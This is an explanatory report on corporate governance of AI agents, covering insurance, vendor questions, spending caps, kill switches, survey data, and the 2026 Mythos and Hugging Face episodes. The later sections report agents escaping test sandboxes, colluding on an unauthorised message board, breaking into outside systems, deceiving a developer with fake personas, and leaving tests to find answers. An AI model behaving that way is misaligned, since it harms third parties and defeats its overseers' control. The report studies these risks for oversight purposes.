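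Companies can buy more specialised insurance from Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL against problems such as models that underperform or make things up, and the insurer CFC has added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*). An agent that knowingly works around a rule might count as underperforming, but a careful buyer would ask the insurer to confirm that in writing.

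### Why an insurer may succeed where an engineer fails

Suppose the person who read the payment agent's log tells the head of finance that the agent may find another way around its limit. The head of finance can disagree, because the warning is one person's prediction. Then the company's insurer asks at renewal whether any AI system can make payments without approval, and says it won't cover losses from any that can.

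Even if the head of finance thinks this is unreasonable, they still have to choose whether to carry the risk, pay for other cover, ask the vendor to accept more liability or restrict the agent. Carrying the risk probably needs the chief financial officer's approval, and asking the vendor means reopening the contract. The insurer has put a price and a deadline on the possibility that the agent is misaligned, but hasn't proved that it is.

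Salangsang says that insurers now look at AI policies, lists of AI tools and risk assessments when they set prices and terms. AIUC makes the most direct link between vendors and insurance, since its certificate helps a vendor get insured. But no company seems to have said publicly that it changed an AI contract because an insurer insisted, so there is evidence of these procedures but so far none that they change companies' decisions.

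Insurers also can't get every risk into a contract this way. An insurer that excludes an event from coverage no longer has a reason to care whether its customer prevents it. Claims Journal reports discussion of exclusions for cases where one model causes losses at many companies at once, and Salangsang says some insurers already have them. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million but not 10,000 related claims caused by one AI provider's error. A flaw in a widely used model would produce many related claims at once, so insurers may press companies about small failures but not the largest ones.

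### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that Anthropic complied but disagreed with the order, saying it did not specify the national security concerns. According to Stan's *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Anthropic shut off access for everyone to be sure of complying, and restored the models on 1 July.

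Advisers quickly began treating the suspension as a purchasing issue. Gartner's *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards’ Sovereign Strategy* tells chief information officers that relying on one model is "a fatal liability". It advises them to build systems that can switch models quickly and to ask their boards to fund backups. It also warns that going back to an older model from the same vendor is rarely enough to keep important work running. But another Gartner note calls the tactical impact of the suspension limited.

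The calmer note is probably closer to what most customers experienced. Fable 5 had been out for three days, so few companies could have built anything important on it. The withdrawal clearly put dependence on one vendor into board briefings, but there is very little public evidence that it changed what customers bought. No company appears to have announced that it left Anthropic, or signed with a second vendor, because of those 19 days. Some may have done so quietly, and others may have added a backup they already wanted because of price.

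A backup model would also let a company suspend a misaligned model without stopping the work. But the new model may treat the same instructions differently, so AIUC recommends a fresh assessment whenever the underlying model or its provider changes. If the manufacturer's software switched automatically to an untested backup, an agent that nobody had tested would be paying invoices. The manufacturer would need to test the backup as thoroughly as the main model, which makes switching slower to set up and more expensive than Gartner's advice might suggest.

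### Has a customer dropped a vendor over safety?

Companies and governments have refused AI products many times, usually for other reasons, such as privacy, politics or offensive content. Samsung banned staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools in 2023 after engineers pasted in confidential code. Microsoft's president told a Senate hearing in 2025 that the company's employees could not use the Chinese developer DeepSeek's app, citing data security and propaganda. That summer, the US government's purchasing agency reportedly dropped xAI from a planned announcement after its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages, but the agency signed an agreement with the company in September.

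American banks have come closer to refusing AI because of how it might act. *When An AI Agent Calls Your Insurer, Who Sent It?* (Hinton, 2026) cites reports that at least five large banks block outside AI agents from customer accounts, and that the broker Charles Schwab stops Meta's Muse agent from moving money. However, the banks weren't buying the agents, and the five block agents in general rather than judging one developer's safety record. A bank that can't tell who sent an agent, or what the customer allowed it to do, has reason to block even a perfectly aligned one.

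In the most prominent dispute over a vendor's safety policies, the customer objected that the vendor was too cautious. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the government in court. The dispute was largely political and concerned what people might do with AI rather than misalignment, but it showed other vendors that they can lose a customer over a safety commitment.

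Commercial buyers may have similar complaints. Dennis, Harwood and Smith (2026), in *Fable 5’s Guardrails Stagnate Model Progress for Life Sciences CIOs*, warned drug companies and similar businesses that Fable 5's safeguards could make the model less useful to them, and suggested they apply for trusted access to its full abilities. The advice is sensible for a company doing legitimate biological research, but the paper treats a safety measure as a defect.

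There seems to be no public case of a company refusing or leaving a vendor because the vendor's model was misaligned. Some cases may have gone unreported, but companies commonly refuse vendors over privacy, and those refusals do become public. If misalignment often led companies to do the same, a few examples would probably have come out by now.

### Five questions about misalignment

A buyer doesn't need to decide whether a model really has goals of its own. The manufacturer could ask the payment agent's vendor these questions before the trial.

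1. **Has anyone outside your company tested whether this agent works around its limits?** An adequate answer says who ran the test, on which model version and with which tools, and how often the agent failed. The test must include a task that the agent can finish only by breaking a rule. Three failures in 200 attempts, with an explanation of each, is a better answer than "no issues found".
2. **What does the developer's system card report about misaligned behaviour, and what did you change because of it?** The vendor should be able to point to the passage and name a safeguard in its own product. The system card alone isn't enough because, as AIUC notes, a test of the underlying model can't show whether a particular set-up is under control.
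3. **What will the logs contain, and can we read them without asking you?** The logs should cover every action, the permission the agent used and any human approval. They should also include whatever reasoning the vendor can provide. AIUC rightly warns that a model's displayed reasoning may not match how it reached a decision, so a harmless explanation proves little. But a written plan to split a payment is still good reason to stop the agent.
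4. **When will you tell us about a change of model, or about misbehaviour at another customer?** The answer should be a contract term with a deadline, such as notice before any change and within three days of an incident. It should cover incidents that caused no loss and involved no attacker.
5. **Can we suspend the agent ourselves, and do we keep paying if we do?** The vendor should demonstrate the suspension during the trial, including what happens to a half-finished payment. The contract should let the customer suspend the agent without penalty after it has worked around a limit, even if the vendor calls the event a software error.

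A customer paying €60,000 a year will struggle to change a frontier developer's standard contract, and a small vendor that builds on someone else's model may not know the answer to the second question. The manufacturer can still test the agent itself, keep its own payment logs and hold the only key to the payment system. It should also decide which answers would end the purchase before it sends the questions, because the head of finance wants the agent and will otherwise probably accept any answer.

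## Deploying AI agents: limits, approvals and the power to stop them

A company that buys an AI agent has to decide what it will allow the agent to do. These permissions largely determine how much harm the agent can cause if it misbehaves, whatever the reason.

### Setting up an agent

Suppose the manufacturer also sells spare parts to the public through a website, and its customer service team uses an AI agent for refunds. At first the agent reads each request, looks up the order and drafts a decision. An employee then clicks to pay. After three months, the head of customer service wants the agent to pay small refunds itself.

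| Question | While the agent drafts | Once the agent pays |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks? | Recommending refunds on website orders | Paying those refunds, but not changing prices or orders |
| What access? | Reading orders and customers' messages | Also sending money to the card that paid for the order |
| Which actions need approval? | Every payment | Refunds above €100, and any second refund on one order |
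| What goes in the log? | The draft and the employee's decision | Every payment, the order behind it, and the agent's stated reasoning |
| Who can stop it? | Any employee, by ignoring the drafts | Any customer service supervisor, the finance team, the CISO |
| What would justify more freedom? | Drafts that staff rarely correct | A clean record, tests of unusual situations, and a review by someone outside the team |

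The company can write the €100 limit into the agent's instructions or build it into the payment software, which would reject larger payments. O'Flaherty (2026), in *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, distinguishes what an agent is allowed to do from what it is able to do. An instruction sets only what the agent is allowed to do, so it fails if the agent misreads or ignores it.

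Many companies rely on instructions anyway. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, most of whom agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But when they named their two main controls, only a quarter picked an explicit definition of what an agent may do, making it the least common choice. Constraints built into the AI itself were among the most common, along with human oversight and external containment.

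Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that nobody wants to disrupt a useful workflow. Companies therefore plan to tighten the limits once they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio sells software for containing attacks, so it benefits if companies set limits from outside. His explanation is still believable, because a head of customer service who takes away access that the team has come to depend on will disrupt its work, whenever that happens.

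### From drafting to paying: a worked example

In this invented case, customers make 500 refund requests a day. Of these, 450 are for €100 or less and average €30, so the agent would normally pay out €13,500 a day without approval. The other 50 still go to an employee. During the drafting stage, staff found that 2% of the small refunds the agent recommended were wrong. An employee costs €25 an hour and takes three minutes to handle a refund.

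If the agent pays the small refunds itself, ordinary mistakes will cost 450 × 2% × €30, or €270 a day. The team will save 22.5 hours of work a day, worth €562.50. The change looks worthwhile, with a net gain of €292.50 a day.

That calculation leaves out days when something goes badly wrong. A software update might make the agent treat every past order as a refund request, or the agent might start paying everyone who complains because that closes complaints fastest. If the payment system accepts ten payments a minute, the agent could make 14,400 payments in a day, which at €100 each would cost the company €1.44 million. The approval threshold would not help, because no single payment exceeds it. A daily cap of about one and a half times the normal total would limit the day's loss to €20,000.

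Suppose such a day comes once in 2,000 days, or about every five and a half years.

| Per day | Without a cap | With a €20,000 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | €270 | €270 |
| Worst-case loss | €1,440,000 | €20,000 |
| Worst case averaged over 2,000 days | €720 | €10 |
| Total expected loss | €990 | €280 |
| Staff time saved | €562.50 | €562.50 |
| Expected result | Loss of €427.50 | Gain of €282.50 |

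The cap makes the difference between losing and gaining money, even though it has no effect on an ordinary day.

Nobody knows the chance of a disastrous day, and three months of drafting can't measure it well. The company breaks even if such days come once in about 4,900 days (more than 13 years) without the cap, or once in 68 days with it. Ninety days without a disaster are some evidence that the rate is below one in 68, but almost no evidence that it is below one in 4,900. Even an agent that failed badly on one day in 100 would have a 40% chance of getting through 90 days without a disaster. A company with a good cap therefore needs much less evidence before it can sensibly let an agent act.

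If the cap resets at midnight and the agent goes wrong on a Friday evening, the company could lose up to €80,000 by Monday morning. If hitting the cap suspends the agent until a person restarts it, the company can lose at most €20,000. After a product recall, however, genuine refunds may exceed the cap, and customers will then have to wait. Someone outside customer service should approve any increase, or the team may raise the cap whenever it gets in the way.

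The head of customer service might later ask to raise the approval threshold to €200. A low error rate would be good evidence for this change, which would expose the company to more ordinary mistakes but leave the most it could lose in a day at €20,000. The same error rate would be weak evidence for raising the cap, because that would increase the most the company could lose in a day.

### How much freedom companies give agents

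*Stop scaling agentic AI on operating models built for control* (Daher, Fersht and Biswas, 2026), from the analyst firm HFS Research and the Indian IT company Infosys, is the most detailed study of how far companies go with AI agents. It is based on a survey of 505 decision-makers at some of the world's largest companies. The report has a 2026 copyright date but does not give the survey dates.

HFS's report describes the most advanced agents at 60% of companies as performing "simple, rules-based tasks". Respondents chose from five levels of capability, and HFS combined the 29% who said their best agent executes one task with the 31% who said it handles multi-step logic. The survey's example of multi-step logic is an agent that processes an invoice and sends it for approval, which is fairly similar to the manufacturer's payment agent. Another 20% said their best agent makes decisions based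 on context, 13% said it sets goals and changes its plans, and 7% said it coordinates with people or other agents on its own.

Of the respondents, 54% said they confined their most advanced agent to a single task, process or department, while 16% said it operates across the whole enterprise. Asked about sensitive data, 12% were comfortable trusting agents to use it responsibly, 53% allowed access under clear rules for particular uses, 26% allowed only limited access with strict oversight, and 8% actively restricted access. HFS describes the 12% as comfortable with "broad access", although the answer they chose does not mention how broad the access would be.

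Of the companies that HFS classed as pioneers, 59% were comfortable with agents making autonomous decisions, compared with 7% of those just starting out. Experience may have reassured the pioneers, or companies that already trusted agents may have deployed more of them. The comparison may also be partly circular, because HFS lists this comfort among the typical characteristics of a pioneer.

Daher and colleagues treat most of this caution as an obstacle, as their title suggests. Infosys has a commercial interest in that view, and it used its announcement of the findings to promote Topaz, its AI offering, as a way to move beyond experiments. A reader more worried about safety could see the same figures as good news.

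Other surveys suggest companies are less careful. In Zorz's, 70% said they now let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) covers a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million. Depending on the type of AI, 54% to 59% said their teams' systems could either follow set rules without routine human checks or complete entire processes without human approval. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports on a December survey of 1,754 senior leaders by EY and Oxford Economics, in which 41% said agents could make or approve material business decisions. Only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents.

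These results can all be true, because an agent can do a simple task without supervision. The refund agent would count among HFS's 60%, but without a cap it could still lose €1.44 million in a day. The HFS survey may also be older than the others, and companies have been loosening approvals quickly.

One survey suggests that companies are becoming more cautious about AI agents. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 42% of VentureBeat's August respondents at companies with autonomous agents expected to keep human review of changes to live systems, up from 20% in July. The share that had dropped such review for some changes, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% to 56%. The August sample had only 140 people, all volunteers, and was not the same group as in July. But the second share also fell among final purchasing decision-makers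 alone, so a change in who answered doesn't fully explain the drop.

Respondents had some reason to distrust automated tests. Among those whose companies test AI before deploying it, 61% said an agent or AI feature had passed testing and then caused a failure that affected customers.

### What happens after an incident

IBM (2026) published the largest of these recent surveys to cover incidents. From 14 to 24 September, the polling firm Censuswide surveyed 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Eighty per cent said an AI-related incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year. Of those, 40%, or 32% of the whole sample, said their organisation had changed an AI governance policy or framework in response.

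The 80% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because IBM counted agent failures, exposed data, wrong decisions and security breaches, whether the board debated them or they went no higher than the chief information officer. Only 35% of respondents said they had agents in production, so at least 45% of the sample must have had an incident serious enough to count without currently running agents in production.

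The 40% is also hard to interpret. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, points out that a company can act on an incident without changing its policy, for example by retraining staff or changing software. The manufacturer would not count among the 40% if it cut the refund agent's limit to €50 without changing its policy, but it would if it rewrote the policy and left the agent alone. Because the figure counts policy changes, the number of companies that restricted or stopped a system could be higher or lower.

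IBM also asked what companies do when they want to deploy AI faster than their governance is ready for. A third delay deployment until governance is ready, while 56% continue within agreed risk limits, as the manufacturer would if it let the refund agent pay under a cap. Whether this is reckless depends on how the company chose the limits. Only 37% of respondents had a formal, board-reviewed estimate of the financial risk from gaps in their AI governance, so at least 19% continue within limits without one.

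Almost all organisations (98%) had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, and 26% had a board committee for AI. But when IBM asked who is responsible if an agent causes harm, only 17% gave the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer. IBM calls this a lack of consensus, which is true across companies, but each company could still be clear about who is responsible. HFS has better evidence of confusion within companies. Among its respondents, 28% reported fragmented or competing accountability for agents, 20% said ownership was still under debate or evolving, and 4% said nobody was clearly accountable.

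The executives did not agree about legal liability for serious harm either. A fifth would split it between the vendor and the company using the AI, 19% wanted an adequate regulatory framework, which does not yet exist, and 14% would place it on the vendor. Fifty-four percent admitted to gaps in how their governance covers AI used by vendors and partners, and only 13% required independent assurance or certification.

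Three-quarters of the executives expected agents to have some autonomy over decisions by 2027, but only 37% said their governance was designed to scale with agents. Still, 54% governed agents under a separate framework from generative AI tools, and 38% added controls for agents to a shared framework. IBM sells both AI and advice on governing it, so it gains if executives conclude that they need more of each.

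### Who can stop an agent

IBM's respondents also said what they would need by 2027 to manage agents that act without approval at each step. A third chose legal or contractual rules on vendors' liability, 32% defined points at which a person must take over, 30% real-time monitoring and audit trails, and 29% the ability to halt agents across the company immediately. The percentages are too close to show a clear priority.

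Few companies seem able to stop agents automatically. The 17.5% in Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* (2026) comes from a survey by Salt Security, a vendor, which also found that 12.5% fully track what their agents do. Zorz reports that only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes, although 84% claimed to know how AI systems access their data. A supervisor can't stop a misbehaving agent in time if nobody sees what it is doing.

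A switch that halts every agent at once also stops the ones that work, so people will hesitate to use it when that would leave invoices unpaid and customers unanswered. In Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026), Sharda Tickoo of the security company TrendAI calls such a "kill switch" the last line of defence. She would rather give several specialised agents narrow access, so that one wrong decision does limited damage.

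A narrow switch is also cheap to use. Stopping the refund agent for a day costs the manufacturer €562.50 in staff time, while a disaster could cost €20,000 even with the cap. A supervisor should therefore stop the agent if she thinks the chance that a disaster has begun is above about 3%. Most people would want to be much more certain than that before switching off their manager's project, so the company has to tell supervisors in advance that it won't blame them for false alarms.

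Nandakumara argues that the business leader who approved an agent should be responsible for the outcome, and the CISO for the agent's access limits and how quickly the company can stop it. This division is sensible because a business leader who gets credit for the agent's savings, such as the head of customer service, would be slow to give them up. Restarting an agent should also take more authority than stopping it. Otherwise, an agent that a supervisor suspends may be running again the next day, before anyone has read the log. The vendor's contract has to permit these controls, but the company decides when to stop the agent.

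### Why companies limit their agents

According to Business Standard's subheading, "Fear of rogue agents" is leading companies to limit their agents' autonomy. The article relies largely on the HFS study, which gives different reasons. Asked about barriers to expanding their use of agents, 44% of HFS's respondents chose data and infrastructure, 39% cybersecurity and 32% a shortage of skills. "Leadership misalignment", chosen by 29%, refers to disagreement among managers. The list of barriers did not include an agent pursuing the wrong goal, so the survey could not show whether that fear was common.

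The most common reason respondents gave for not delegating more of their own work to an agent was privacy and tracking (47%), followed by errors that could affect customers, performance or compliance (40%). Only 14% said they did not fully trust AI to make the right decisions, while 29% worried that delegating would reduce their own visibility or influence. Some limits on agents may therefore protect a manager's position more than the company.

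Other surveys also found worries about security. In an IBM survey of technology chiefs covered by IT-Online, 59% named security and compliance as top barriers to expanding their use of agents. HFS probably overstates the problem when it says more than half of companies need a major redesign of their security. Only 23% said they needed significant upgrades, and HFS seems to have added the 29% who said they could adapt existing measures to reach that figure.

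Regulation is another motive. In IBM's September survey, 41% of executives in the EU were speeding up spending on governance before the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect in December 2027. British executives most often cited the expectations of their industry's regulator.

An outsider can't tell from a limit on access which of these motives a manager had for setting it, because the same limit helps with all of them. Suppose the refund agent can send money only to the card that paid for the order. A mistaken refund then at least goes to a real customer, and an attacker who takes over the agent can't easily send the money to himself. The agent never uses the company's records of customers' bank accounts, so it doesn't matter if they are out of date. And if the agent starts handing out refunds to close complaints faster, it has fewer ways to do so.

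Limiting AI agents' access is weak evidence that a company worries about misalignment, because companies also limit access for other reasons. As an invented example, suppose 20 of 100 companies worry about misalignment, and 18 of them limit their agents' access. Of the other 80, 68 do the same for other reasons. Then 86 companies limit access, and only 21% of those worry about misalignment, barely more than the 20% of all 100.

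A control that companies rarely adopt unless they worry about misalignment would be a better clue to their motives. Suppose 20 of 100 companies have this worry, and 8 of them test their agents on tasks that an agent can finish only by breaking a rule, while only 4 of the other 80 do. Then two-thirds of the companies that run the test worry about misalignment. A company's motive would also affect when it loosens its limits.

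| Main worry | What the company would add | When it would allow more freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unreliability | Error counts on routine requests; a more accurate model | When the agent makes fewer mistakes than staff |
| Security | Checks on where instructions come from; tests by outside attackers | When testers can no longer take over the agent |
| Missing data | Connected systems, corrected records | When the agent can get complete, current data |
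| Misalignment | Tasks that conflict with a rule; an independent reader for the logs; checks on other agents using the same model | When the agent has kept to its limits under pressure, including when nobody seemed to be checking |

A company worried about random errors might have a second copy of the same model check each refund. To guard against misalignment, it would want a person or a different model to check refunds, because a copy may be misaligned in the same way. Switching to a more capable model could also reduce errors, but the new model might be better at finding ways around a limit.

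Arun Ramchandran, who runs the digital engineering company QBurst, makes an argument close to this last one in Business Standard. He recommends that most companies use cheaper, less capable models for now, partly because he sees "an inherent conflict between the alignment and capability of these models". This is a rare case of an executive citing alignment as a reason to deploy less powerful AI. But he also cites cost and security, and the article names no company that followed his advice. The article also says, at odds with its own subheading, that companies worry less about agents with their own agenda than about unpredictable systems making unintended decisions.

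More of VentureBeat's respondents planned to keep human approval in August, but they did not say why, and Plumb notes that the data does not establish a cause. July's break-in at Hugging Face is an obvious possible cause, as are failures in the companies' own systems. Asked which area of reliability spending would grow most, 30% picked human review and 11% picked safety and policy evaluation, which includes testing whether an agent follows policy and refuses when it should. The 11% figure suggests that misalignment was not the main worry, but this evidence is weak because a human reviewer might also catch a misaligned agent.

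## Two severe warnings of 2026 and what companies did about them

Outsiders can rarely tell why a company set a limit on an AI agent from the limit alone. The reason is easier to find when there was a warning with a known date, because they can look at what companies did next. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not release it to the public. This warning concerned catastrophic risk, since criminals or hostile governments could use such a model for large cyberattacks. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This looked like misalignment, because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

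### Who told the banks about Mythos

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave selected organisations early access so that they could fix their security flaws before other developers caught up. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's description of the programme, lists JPMorgan Chase as the only bank among the launch partners and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley also have access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026).

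On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs at the Treasury. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, could not attend. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) relied on unnamed sources for these details, but White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that he said Bessent had gone through the cyber risks "to make sure that they were aware of them".

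The meeting was a little less unusual than the headlines suggested. Many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry event, and Goldman's David Solomon said the group had visited the Treasury about cybersecurity before (quoted in Constellation Research's *JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs on Anthropic's Mythos, AI cyber risks*). Still, chief executives rarely receive warnings about AI from the country's two most senior financial officials.

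What reached the directors is much less clear. The meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement, according to *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* in the Yale Journal on Regulation. A director would have heard about it from the chief executive or read about it in the news a few days later. The article, by a master's student at Cornell Law School, proposes that officials write a summary of such meetings and that banks pass it to the board's risk committee. It notes that no court has decided whether a warning of this kind is a red flag that directors must act on. If courts follow the Boeing ruling, it would be hard to accuse a director of ignoring a warning he or she never saw.

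Power and water companies heard later and less directly. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported that in mid-April, infrastructure security firms did not appear to have much of a presence among those with early access, and that the Trump administration had cut the agency that would normally help utilities respond. Officials did encourage utility executives and AI developers to talk to each other, a representative of the American Public Power Association told S&P Global (2026). On 2 June, eight weeks after the launch, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

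### What the banks changed

The best evidence is Reuters' report of 12 May. Several people familiar with the banks' work said that Mythos was finding hundreds to thousands of flaws of low or moderate severity, and was particularly good at combining minor flaws into a serious one. Banks were fixing in days some flaws that they might previously have left for weeks. They were also replacing old software, telling smaller banks what they had found, and preparing to take systems offline more often. The sources were anonymous, but their accounts are specific and consistent. This is evidence of a decision because the banks changed how they worked for a known reason.

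AI can leave a bank more exposed to attack even if the bank fixes flaws as quickly as before. Suppose attackers used to need 30 days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, and a bank installed the fix after 14. The bank was protected 16 days before an attack was possible. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the same bank is exposed for 13 days per flaw. Cutting the repair time to three days reduces the exposure to two. These figures are invented, but they fit the view of Buck Rogers, a former security chief at the Bank of England. He told Mousavizadeh and Ayles (2026), in *Much ado about Mythos*, that the model had changed the tempo of cyber risk rather than the risk itself.

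It is unclear whether the banks moved fast enough. One banker told Mousavizadeh and Ayles that early tests had produced a year's worth of repairs. On 5 May, Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed that other leading developers were one to three months behind his company and Chinese models perhaps six to 12 months behind (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question*). If the banker and Amodei were both right, a bank working at its old speed would have finished the repairs after most of its potential attackers had a similar tool. But Tal Kollender of the security company Remedio told American Banker's *'Knock on wood'* that a hurried fix can cause new problems, which the bank then has to undo while it remains exposed.

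There is less evidence about budgets. Solomon said Goldman was "accelerating" its investment in cyber defences, but he gave no figure and added that there was "nothing new in that focus". A consultant quoted by American Banker told boards to prepare for some security spending to as much as double, though consultants make money by selling such advice.

Public statements also varied with the audience. Dimon told investors in April that JPMorgan was "very well protected". Three weeks later, on stage at an Anthropic event, he called the danger "very high risk", according to American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'*. A chief executive has reason to reassure shareholders, and Anthropic wanted to sell to banks. Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan Asset Management wrote that it sometimes felt like "an arsonist selling fire extinguishers". The comparison is slightly unfair, since the flaws existed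 before Anthropic looked for them.

### More AI, with less human review

None of this led the banks to use less AI. On the earnings calls of 13 to 16 April, executives at JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley, Goldman and BNY said their banks were testing or using Mythos, and several described plans to expand AI elsewhere. BNY's chief executive described the bank's approach as bringing a "superpower" inside to defend itself. Cybersecurity Dive (2026), which covered the calls, also cites a KPMG survey in which banks' planned AI spending had risen by a third in a quarter. That survey covered January to March, so it cannot show how banks reacted to Mythos, which was announced in April.

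SouthState, a bank that provides services to other banks, went further in its advice to smaller banks. Its article *How to explain the Claude Mythos risk to your bank board* (2026) offers directors a useful 90-day plan, which includes limiting how long a known flaw may stay exposed, drilling for an attack that unfolds within hours, and reporting the results to the risk committee. The article also tells banks to reconsider requiring a person to approve what AI does. For tasks such as cyber defence, it recommends that people instead monitor tested AI while it works at full speed.

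This may be right for blocking an attack at three in the morning. But a bank that followed the advice would respond to a dangerous AI model by giving its own AI more freedom, and the article's five consequences for management do not include misbehaviour by the defending AI. The article also claims that "any kid with Mythos" could bring down a bank, but Anthropic had not released Mythos to the public.

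### Regulators added a deadline

The US meeting left banks to decide what to do. Pape (2026), in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*, noted at the end of May that American regulators had still set no formal expectations. President Trump's executive order of 2 June created a voluntary process for developers to show models to the government before release, and directed the Treasury to set up a clearing house for software flaws. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) explained both measures to the firm's clients.

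In a joint written statement on 15 May, the UK's Treasury, central bank and financial regulator said that frontier models could already do more in cybersecurity than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost (FCA). Their list of what firms should do begins with governance and the role of boards, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE, FCA and HMT joint statement on AI frontier models* (2026).

The European Central Bank (ECB) went furthest. On 7 July it wrote to the chief executives of the eurozone's largest banks. A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026) reports that each bank had to submit an action plan by 31 October. According to A&O Shearman's *ECB calls significant institutions to draft an action plan* (2026), the letter made each bank's management body primarily responsible and suggested that it might need to revisit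 technology spending, staffing and how much technology risk the bank accepts. Pape (2026), in *ECB tells banks*, adds that the order covered the European units of JPMorgan, Goldman, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley. American banks therefore received a written warning from the ECB, after only a spoken one in Washington.

The letter also requires banks to identify the outside software they depend on and get assurance that their technology suppliers are prepared, according to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026). The ECB intends to share the trends it finds in the plans, which should eventually show how much the banks changed. Until then, the deadline is strong evidence that banks have a procedure to follow, but weaker evidence that their decisions changed.

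Banks also used the warning to ask for relief. AFME, which lobbies for banks in Europe, asked the ECB to delay inspections and security tests and cancel a questionnaire so that specialists could work on repairs. The argument is reasonable because the same few people do both jobs, but banks would ask for this relief in any year if they thought the ECB might agree.

### What happened at Hugging Face

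On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test, although many early reports said they were trying to get the answers.

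Reports of similar incidents with other developers' models soon followed, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems, one of which had gone unnoticed for months. On 5 August, Meta said one of its models had breached an outside company during a test, and the UK's AI Security Institute described a test in which an Anthropic model had invented online personas to trick a developer into accepting malicious code. A few days later, researchers found that a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot had left its test environment to look up answers. A company that wanted to leave OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident would therefore have struggled to find a leading vendor without a similar incident.

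### What business readers learned

The trade press quickly turned the incidents into advice about permissions. TechTarget tells technology managers to ask what an agent might do once it has access to the company's systems, and how fast they could stop it. The article correctly explains that an agent need not be malicious to cause harm, because it "could simply pursue a legitimate goal" in a way that nobody expected, which is close to a definition of misalignment.

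*Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026) appeared in CRN, a magazine for companies that resell and install technology. Alspach cautions that the incidents may not apply broadly to businesses that don't test frontier models, and that developers had deliberately reduced the safeguards in some of the tests. The resellers and consultants he interviewed concluded more generally that customers cannot rely on an AI provider's built-in safeguards. Kristin Lowery of the security firm Optiv called the behaviour "a repeatable risk pattern" and said many organisations have no reliable list of where their agents are running. Several of the firms in the article sell help with tracking agents.

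Security products soon followed the news. *More agents go rogue* (Hof, 2026), a column of 25 September, linked to seven announcements from the previous ten days by companies working on AI agent security, including a kill switch and a way to undo an agent's actions. OpenAI and Anthropic also released new models that week, both on the same day. A reader could learn from this coverage that agents were dangerous and that products were on sale to address the danger, but the option of using fewer agents got much less attention.

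### What boards asked

The most direct testimony comes from Anna Collard of KnowBe4, which sells security training. *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros* (Tredger, 2026), a 2 October article for the South African technology site ITWeb, quotes her as saying, "Nobody I speak to is cancelling agent programmes, but the questions have changed." She said boards now ask what an agent can reach if it decides to, whether anyone watches it in real time, and whether the vendor can prove that its own models are contained.

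Richard Ford of the security company Integrity360 said customers were asking for penetration tests by AI agents, which try to break into a company's systems to find its weak points. He said the request comes from the CISO after the board has seen headlines like those about Hugging Face, which described AI agents getting out of control during hacking exercises. Ford said the tests have to be done in a controlled way.

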